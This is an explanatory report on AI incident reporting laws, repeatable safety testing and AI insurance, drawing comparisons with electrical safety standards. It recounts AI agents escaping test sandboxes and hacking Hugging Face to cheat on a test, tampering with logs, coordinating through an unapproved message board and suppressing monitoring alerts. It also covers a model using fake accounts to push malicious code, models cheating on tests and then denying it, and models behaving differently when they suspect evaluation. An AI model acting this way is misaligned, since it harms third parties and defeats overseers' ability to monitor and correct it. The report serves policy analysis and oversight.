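Chatbots therefore seem to have become safer per conversation while the total number of bad responses grew. The database counts show only the growth. A bad response does not necessarily injure anyone, and the estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. The estimate could also miss a worsening problem among teenagers. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty in their figures, they gave a 59% probability that harm per use was falling while total harm grew, and 10% that use and harm per use were both rising. In the rest of their simulations, the trend was too weak to classify.

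The estimate was possible only because OpenAI chose to publish its figures. Google had not released a comparable figure for its Gemini models by May 2026. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't report failed attempts.

### What companies must report

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. The American state laws apply to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models.

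| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Are near misses included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers, to national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers, to the European AI Office | Without undue delay | No |
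| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger | Only certain kinds of deception by a model |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours | As in California |

A 2026 amendment postponed the EU AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, so that part of the Act may produce few reports for some time. The amendment did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

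SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three of them require actual harm:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt or killed.

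The remaining kind is a near miss, where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring it out. New York and Illinois use the same definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

The AI Incident Database includes near harm, but the OECD and EU definitions of an incident require actual harm. The OECD's monitor also lists "hazards", meaning potential dangers. The United Airlines near miss of 1974, which could have warned TWA's pilots, would not count as an incident under the OECD or EU definition if an AI system had caused it.

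An incident report under SB 53 can be very short. According to the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack, it must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. It does not have to include the cause or the fix, which another developer would need to avoid the same failure.

These reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services may share them with the governor, the legislature or federal agencies, and must write a yearly summary. CalMatters (2025) noted that the summary will be anonymous, so readers won't learn which models were involved. NASA also removes names from its aviation reports, but it publishes the accounts.

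The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027. In Europe, reports go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues found that none of them has to combine or publish what it receives. So there is no official public count yet of the reports companies have filed under these laws.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Some companies have made voluntary commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind, although the company said it aimed to tell governments if a model posed a serious,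 unmitigated risk to public safety.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An unusually serious failure tested these arrangements when Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had stopped the attack and told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

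Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. The company had been testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find answers to the test. Hugging Face published first, but OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity, so the company might have disclosed the incident anyway.

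More details came out over the next six weeks. On 28 July, OpenAI said its agents had also used four accounts on other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. Fortune (2026) described a 23-page Hugging Face report to which OpenAI had contributed. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and outside investigators published their findings.

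The event also shows how hard incidents are to count. It involved one main victim, four accounts elsewhere and more than 17,000 automated actions, but the OECD monitor lists it as a single entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026).

### What the investigators could and could not examine

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that three people worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. They focused on the period from 7 to 13 July.

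The investigation found that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, had used a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the same investigation, says the agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs.

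OpenAI's first account described models searching for test answers, which might lead other developers to store their answers more securely. The later findings also gave developers reasons to watch for cooperation between agents and to protect their logs.

The investigators reported that, apart from what they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI had limited what they could investigate. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, the extent of its security failures or how well it had responded.

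The public therefore learned more about the agents than about the company that ran them. Arnold and Llerena had listed questions a useful report should answer, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the company took to detect the breach and whether it had seen similar incidents before. A developer trying to prevent the same failure would need these answers too. OpenAI's own report may have covered some of them, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the company had still not disclosed some things.

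The agents had exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software, and OpenAI reported the flaw to that company. Computer security already has routines for such reports, including a shared catalogue of publicly disclosed flaws, but no comparable routine exists for reporting that agents have cooperated to cheat. According to The Decoder, METR has asked companies to log such behaviour systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the investigations.

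### Why California's law did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody was physically hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could have applied.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that this clause arguably didn't apply either. They noted that public information did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, and they doubted that the break-in showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The investigators' later finding about the logs strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive, but it doesn't settle whether the risk of catastrophe was materially higher.

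Under the law, a company must therefore decide whether an event is serious enough to report before anyone has properly investigated it. Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting should help establish how serious an event is, rather than depend on the company already knowing. They would require companies to report unexpected behaviour and failed safeguards even when nobody is hurt, including in models used only internally.

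A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services replied that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. With a low reporting threshold, officials could also receive thousands of trivial reports and miss the important ones. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could combine less urgent events into periodic reports.

Voluntary disclosure filled part of the gap, but it is hard to know how much. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that tied OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which the company had not disclosed. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out in July that other developers could have had such incidents without disclosing them. Meta's disclosure soon afterwards supported this point.

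### Has any rule changed because of a report?

The break-in led to calls for new rules. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive asked for a law requiring AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents. Later that month OpenAI, which had opposed an earlier California safety bill, asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the legislative session was almost over and the changes might not pass in time.

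On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). This is close to the electrical pattern, in which a failure led to a rule, but the order is an early step. It also followed a failure that made headlines around the world. Electrical insurers learned from small burn-outs as well, and a reporting system would have to include minor AI failures too.

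Supporters of SB 53 expect its benefits to come later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for future policy. It also says California must ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. He accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

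OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the break-in and strengthened its safeguards.

Bonta also used against OpenAI its own disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. This seems closer to SB 53's clause on deception than the break-in does, because the agents were apparently doing ordinary work rather than taking a test. If OpenAI reported this behavior to the state, the public would not necessarily know, because such reports are confidential.

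Other companies may conclude from the lawsuit that they should disclose less. Aviation reduces the fear of reporting by protecting pilots who report unintentional mistakes, but SB 53's confidentiality doesn't stop a state from suing over the same event. The lawsuit could also encourage disclosure. Bonta complains that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the extent of its violations, and a court can order a company to hand over documents it would never have published, so a company might prefer to disclose a failure early and on its own terms.

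The number of incidents is also disputed. A machine-written summary in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) says Bonta called the break-in one of "80 known incidents". If the figure is right, it is large compared with the AI Index's 362 for all of 2025, but the comparison means little unless both counts use the same definition of an incident.

### The record that would settle the question

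California's first summary will be early evidence, but a low number would be hard to interpret. The Hugging Face break-in did not qualify, so a total of zero could mean that nothing serious had happened or that the threshold was too high.

A more useful record would include near misses, with one definition of what counts as one. For each event, it would describe what the system did, which safeguards failed, the likely cause and what the company changed. It would also include how much the system was used, so readers could calculate a rate. Harm spread thinly across many people would need separate data, such as regular surveys and comparisons between versions of a model.

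Someone would also have to check how complete the record was. Independent evaluators could search a sample of companies' logs for incidents and count how many the companies had already reported. If they found 40 and the companies had reported 30 of them, the reporting system would be catching about three-quarters of the incidents that evaluators can find. The system could still miss failures that left no trace in the logs, including any that an agent had concealed.

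Finally, the record would have to lead to new or revised requirements. A 2001 survey found that many installed ground-fault interrupters no longer worked, and the product standard later required them to monitor themselves. The equivalent for AI would be a published requirement that cites specific incident reports as its reason, followed by a drop in the rate of the failures described in those reports among the companies that adopted it.

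## Whether an AI failure can be turned into a repeatable test

A report of an AI failure describes what went wrong once. To put the lesson into a standard, someone has to build a test that other laboratories can repeat. According to Cheit, a product-testing laboratory such as UL needs test methods that are "defensible, reproducible, and relatively inexpensive". They have to be defensible because a manufacturer whose product fails will challenge an arbitrary test. UL's trip test for ground-fault interrupters meets all three conditions because the laboratory only has to create a small leak of current and time how long the interrupter takes to cut the power.

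### Why misuse is hard to test

About 60 people died in an estimated 1,900 home fires involving kerosene heaters in 1987, according to the CPSC's *Getting Ready For Cold Weather*. One cause of such fires is flare-up, an uncontrolled flame that can occur when the owner uses the wrong or contaminated fuel.

UL tested the heaters with certified kerosene, as the manufacturers' instructions specified. To test for flare-up, it would have had to add gasoline, and Cheit saw no obvious or easily defensible way to decide how much. A trace would represent the mistake of carrying kerosene home in an old gasoline can, and a larger amount would represent a worse mistake. With enough gasoline every heater fails, so a buyer couldn't use the results to choose a safer one.

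Some accidents are easier to turn into standard tests. The safety guide *Unvented Portable Kerosene Heaters* explains that UL 647, the product standard for these heaters, requires the flame to go out within 30 seconds if the heater tips over. Laboratories also push a jointed probe through the guards of many household products to imitate someone poking a finger inside.

Manufacturers can also reduce a hazard that nobody knows how to test. The federal court opinion in *National Kerosene Heater Ass'n, Inc. v. Com. of Mass* (1987) describes newer heaters with fuel storage limits, temperature guards and shut-off devices meant to reduce flare-ups and other dangers.

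A tightly controlled test can miss a hazard entirely. UL's woodstove tests were so controlled that its engineers never managed to produce creosote, the tarry deposit that causes chimney fires. The National Bureau of Standards did produce it, and measured the fires that followed. Cheit thinks UL's engineers found it hard to take the problem seriously because they had never been able to recreate it.

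These difficulties are greater for a general-purpose model because it has many uses. A tester has to choose a few of them, and a developer whose model fails can object to the choice, as a heater manufacturer could object to the dose of gasoline.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran into this problem in July 2026. It had given several models a hacking exercise with internet access and without the developers' cybersecurity safeguards, and some of them acted against real people. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI acknowledged its own choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". A test without safeguards can show what the underlying model tends to do, but it is less useful for predicting how the model will behave for customers. A standard would have to specify which of the two it measures.

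### How many trials it takes

A working ground-fault interrupter trips whenever the current leak is large enough, and the next one from the same factory will probably do so too. A language model may handle a request well 999 times and badly once, partly because developers usually add some randomness to its choice of words. A tester therefore has to estimate how often the model fails.

Suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials would be 0.999^n. The tester needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

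0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

As a rule of thumb, the number of trials needed to show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below a given limit is 3 divided by that limit, provided no trial fails. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, that is about 3,000 trials. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4,740, and if two fail, to about 6,300.

The cost of a trial depends on the task. Claude Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) that it reads and $40 per million that it writes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A trial in which an agent reads 500,000 tokens and writes 50,000 would cost $6. The table uses that figure and assumes that customers give the model 10 million tasks a day.

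| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Cost of the trials | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $1,800 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $18,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | $1.8 million | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | $18 million | 10 |

A large developer can easily afford the $18,000 test, but a model that barely passes it could still fail 10,000 times a day. That may not matter much if each failure is a clumsy summary, but even ten failures a day would probably matter if each were an unauthorised bank transfer.

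The calculation also requires the trials to be a fair sample of the model's future work. Testing a model on 3,000 refund requests shows nothing about how it handles medical advice, and testing it on 3,000 rewordings of one request shows little about how it handles other requests.

A test result applies only to the version tested. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards on Fable, so a test of one product doesn't establish how the other will behave. The company had released version 5.1 by early September 2026 and replaced it in November. METR (2026) based its findings about Mythos 5.2 on an early snapshot, and its observations date from almost seven weeks before the release.

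### Looking for rare failures in logs

For very rare failures, developers can search records of what their models have done. Anthropic did this in the summer of 2026, after other companies' agents broke out of their tests. It searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January.

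The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An automated scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Four cases in 481 million transcripts is a rate of 1 in 120 million, while three in 141,000 is 1 in 47,000. The rates differ so much because most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the failure probably could not have happened in them. A standard that set a maximum failure rate would therefore have to define which situations count.

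Even at a rate of 1 in 47,000, a test of 3,000 trials would have had only about a 6% chance of catching one such failure. Searching the logs worked better, but only the developer had them, and the first search was incomplete.

### Which came first, the incident or the test?

A UL employee told Cheit that one case can be enough to change a standard: "Somebody loses a finger, let's fix it." That works when the cause is clear. After one AI failure, researchers often can't tell whether the model has a general tendency to fail that way or did something odd once, and they need a test to find out.

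OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025 because it flattered users excessively. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company explained that the results of its usual tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific check for flattery before release and promised to add one. The incident therefore led OpenAI to commit to a kind of test that researchers at Anthropic had already published in 2022 and 2023. Similarly, power companies used ground-fault detection for decades before the electrical code required it in homes.

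In the AISI case, the incident clearly came first. On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed data leaving a test system. It reviewed 122 runs of the hacking exercise and found that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 10 were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the most serious run, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

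AISI's researchers then rebuilt the exercise as a simulation in which nobody could be hurt. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in the simulation too. It did so even in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but models from other developers gave similar results.

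This failure was common enough to study with few runs. It occurred in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%. If the true rate were 21%, another 20 runs would have a 99% chance of producing at least one failure. The simulation could become a shared test if other laboratories could run it and agreed on a pass mark.

### Agents that leave their permitted environment

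Anthropic also tests how often its models leave a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to confine them. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports the improvement in controlled tests.

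It is harder to tell what prompted this test. The comparison appeared in November, after the summer's incidents, but Mythos 5 came out in June. Anthropic may have tested Mythos 5 before its release or run a newer test on it later. The January incident in Anthropic's own logs can't have prompted a test before August, because nobody had noticed it yet.

Another section of the system card for Mythos 5.2, the document in which Anthropic describes its tests of the model, reports a test of the model's tendency to publish harmful content to public software libraries (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). A few months earlier, AISI had seen Mythos 5 try to get malicious code into a public project. The resemblance suggests that the incident influenced the test but doesn't prove it.

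A drop from 39% to 3.1% is a large improvement, but no standard specifies whether 3.1% is low enough. Mowshowitz has a similar complaint about Anthropic's biology tests, on which scores keep rising. He wants the company to make clear what score would have triggered stricter precautions. UL 943 sets such a limit for ground-fault interrupters. Without one, an inspector can use an AI test to see that a model has improved but not to justify rejecting it.

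### Comparing models on cheating

Developers can report a falling failure rate on tests they designed themselves, so outside comparisons are useful. In July 2026, AISI tested five of the most advanced models for cheating on hacking tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

Constantin's article appeared one day after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a test. AISI can hardly have designed, run and reported its own tests in a day, so it probably ran them before the incident became public. But the results came too late to warn OpenAI, whose agents had already carried out the attack.

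In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often AI agents cheated in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These results come closer to what UL does, because one outside organisation gave every model the same tasks. But with only 25 scenarios, small differences in score mean little. If Gray Swan ran each scenario equally often, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for the gap between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, while Gemini 4 Neon and Grok 4.7 would have to differ in at least eleven scenarios to produce the gap between them.

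Google's two models also differ from each other far more than Gemini 4 Neon differs from Fable 5.2. A certificate for a company would therefore be much less informative than one for a particular model.

### When the model suspects a test

An interrupter trips the same way in a laboratory and in a kitchen, but a language model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In 96% of runs of one pre-release AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

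Other developers have the same problem. OpenAI has acknowledged that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months, according to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026).

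Suppose a model completes 3,000 trials without failing, but in 96% of them it considers that it might be in a test. In the worst case, those 2,880 trials show only how it behaves when it suspects a test. The other 120 can rule out only failure rates above about 2.5%, while the full 3,000 seemed to rule out rates above 0.1%. The tester would need about 75,000 trials to get 3,000 in which the model didn't suspect a test.

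This worst case may be too pessimistic, because a model can consider that it is in a test without believing it or changing its behaviour. Anthropic's automated investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases in which awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. They found such cases in 43% of the transcripts from an audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The forum writer cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour.

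A model that suspects it is being tested could become either more careful or more reckless. In AISI's simulation, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of the exercise. A model that wrongly believes it is in a test may do real damage. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that nothing is real. A passed test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model may have been careful only because it suspected a test.

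AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagree over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). An electrical laboratory doesn't have to consider whether a redesigned switch passed because it recognised the test.

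A more closed test environment protects the public, but it may also look less like the real world. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how, after its incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the exercises. It had originally allowed internet access to give the models the tools a real attacker would have.

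Developers can also monitor models outside tests. AIAIAI.FYI lists monitoring during training and internal use among OpenAI's checks, along with AI agents that search for misbehaviour. In ordinary work, a model's behaviour matters whether or not it believes it is being watched. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening.

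### How outside evaluators compare with UL

UL receives samples of a product and inspects the factory at least four times a year, regardless of the manufacturer's record. Outside evaluators of AI work under agreements that vary by developer. Some became more generous in late 2026. Anthropic described a new arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

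| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| UL, for an electrical product | Product samples and factory inspections | The public sees the mark; the test report normally goes to the manufacturer |
| METR, testing Mythos 5.2 before release | The model and some company information | Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary; METR approved the final text |
| METR staff placed at Anthropic | Six people with access similar to an employee's | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
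| Four organisations placed at OpenAI | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | They publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

In some ways AI evaluators see more than UL does. For its test of Mythos 5.2, METR used the model, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. For a separate assessment of how fast AI is accelerating Anthropic's research, it had much more internal information. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers had to trust METR's judgement without seeing that evidence.

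Manufacturers pay UL for both testing and inspections. Cheit found that UL has a reason to enforce its requirements strictly, because inspections bring in income and UL could be liable if a marked product did not comply. The payments also make UL careful not to lose the industry's support, and its engineers talked about "what they can get away with" in their standards. METR tested Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement and AISI is part of the British government, so neither depends on the developer's fees, though both need its permission to test its models.

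UL's greatest advantage is that manufacturers can't easily ignore it. Cheit quotes a popular saying that nobody can market an electric appliance in the United States without a UL listing. UL has this influence partly because of building codes and partly because large retailers write safety standards into their purchase orders.

An AI developer can release a model without any outside evaluation. Anthropic bypassed the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for the first time with Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). AISI did test the next version. Wider access would help evaluators find more failures, but it would not let them keep an unsafe model off the market.

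### Checking test scores against real use

The most useful evidence would be test scores that predict how often models fail after release. The sandbox test could be checked this way, because Mythos 5 failed it about twelve times as often as Mythos 5.2. Suppose Mythos 5 went beyond its permissions 100 times in a million ordinary tasks. If the test predicts real behaviour, Mythos 5.2 should do so about 8 times in a million similar tasks. If it did so 80 times, little of the improvement on the test would have carried over to ordinary tasks, and one possible reason would be that Mythos 5.2 recognised the test.

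The comparison would need usage figures, independent checks of the logs, and similar tasks and safeguards. If the tasks and safeguards differed, a developer could reduce failures by blocking risky requests. This would protect customers, but we would learn little about the test.

Researchers could do the same for several developers at once. If Gray Swan's ranking is informative, customers who give the same work to Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.2 Astra should find far more cheating by Gemini. A second laboratory could write new scenarios for the same kinds of cheating and see whether it gets a similar ranking.

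Some of the test scenarios would have to stay secret until after the models are released, because a model trained on published scenarios may behave well only in those scenarios. UL can publish its tests because a ground-fault interrupter designed to trip at 6 milliamperes also protects people at home.

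## Whether insurers will price AI risk and require safer practice

Insurers may be able to make their clients act when an AI model fails a test, because they can charge careless clients more or refuse to cover them, as New York's fire underwriters threatened to do over bare wires in 1881. An outside evaluator can show that a model fails but can't make anyone act on the result.

To push clients toward safer AI practice, an insurer needs data on how often losses happen and what they cost, or it can't tell which safeguards deserve a discount. It also has to see what its clients actually do, and they must want the cover enough to accept conditions instead of going without.

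Demand for cover depends partly on the law, since companies buy liability insurance in case someone sues them and wins. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on the state's draft AI report, warns that insurance probably won't work without liability. Even with liability, the financial pressure on companies is limited. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that once a disaster would bankrupt a company and exhaust its insurance, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse it gets.

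Insurance can also make clients less careful, because the insurer will pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. He thinks insurance has the most potential to reduce harm from catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, because customers already punish companies for ordinary faults in their products. But insurers are least willing to cover catastrophes.

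### Nine tests of insurability

In 1982 the actuary Baruch Berliner set out nine tests of whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, applied them to generative AI and concluded that it fails three under traditional insurance models.

| Test | What an insurer wants | The difficulty with generative AI | Fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
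| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Without systematic checks, nobody can tell whether failures are random | No |
| Maximum possible loss | No single event is too large to pay for | Faulty or malicious code could disrupt many services | Yes |
| Average loss | A typical claim is moderate | False information and regulators' fines can be very costly | Yes |
| Loss frequency | Enough claims to estimate a rate | There is little past data, though more should come | No |
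| Information | The client doesn't know far more than the insurer | The insurer struggles to check how a client manages its AI | Yes |
| Premiums | The price covers losses and clients can afford it | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms | No |
| Cover limits | The maximum payout is enough for clients | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits | No |
| Public policy | Cover fits society's values | Some AI output is harmful or biased | No |
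| Law | Cover is legal and liability is clear | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing | No |

*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), which summarises the same research, singles out the same three failures. The Association describes the grading as subjective and offers it as a basis for discussion. The grading reflects expert judgement because insurers have few AI claims to measure.

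The evidence on average loss is weaker than it may look. CSIS illustrates the problem with losses it attributes to one kind of failure, a system confidently generating false content. These range from C$812 for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot to a $1.5 billion settlement by Anthropic. But Anthropic's settlement was about copyright, and the engineering firm Arup, another example, lost $25 million to a fraud that used deepfakes. An insurer that priced these risks separately would face a narrower range of losses for each. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey and Abraham (2025) recommend treating AI liability in separate categories. They expect the market to meet the need for cover, as it did for earlier kinds of liability.

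The evidence for the information problem is stronger. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the plan AIUC wrote with insurers and researchers, compares two surveys. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two groups answered different questions, so the gap is only a rough sign that underwriters are too optimistic.

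Clients seem to want cover. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who buy insurance for companies in six countries. More than 90% wanted insurance for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. The Association found this willingness surprisingly high and advised caution, since respondents did not actually have to pay. More than 60% of medium and large firms also believed their existing policies covered these risks, which gives them little reason to accept new conditions.

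### Exclusions first, specialist policies second

Many of those firms may be right for now. Older business policies often don't mention AI, so they may cover an AI loss even though the insurer never charged for that risk. Insurers call this silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that it made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026.

Insurers have begun to remove AI coverage from business policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages their property. In April, The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses from business policies. CSIS counts more than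 60 insurers that filed for exclusions in 2026.

Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG obtained the option but said it had no current plans to use it. Other insurers have since used such exclusions. In September, Rosanes (2026) reported in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that the standard clause was in use. Thousands of policies is still a small share in a country with millions of businesses, and Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies still did not address AI.

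The trend continued through the autumn. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found exclusions spreading through general liability policies and policies that cover professional mistakes. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) predicts disputes over what the new exclusions cover. The Insurance Services Office is also drafting exclusions for AI agents. It confirmed this on 10 July, eleven days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

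A broad exclusion does not reward safety. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company with excellent safeguards would lose cover along with a careless one. Under the 1881 rules, owners could stay insured by making specified changes, but under this clause a company could only avoid AI or bear the risk itself.

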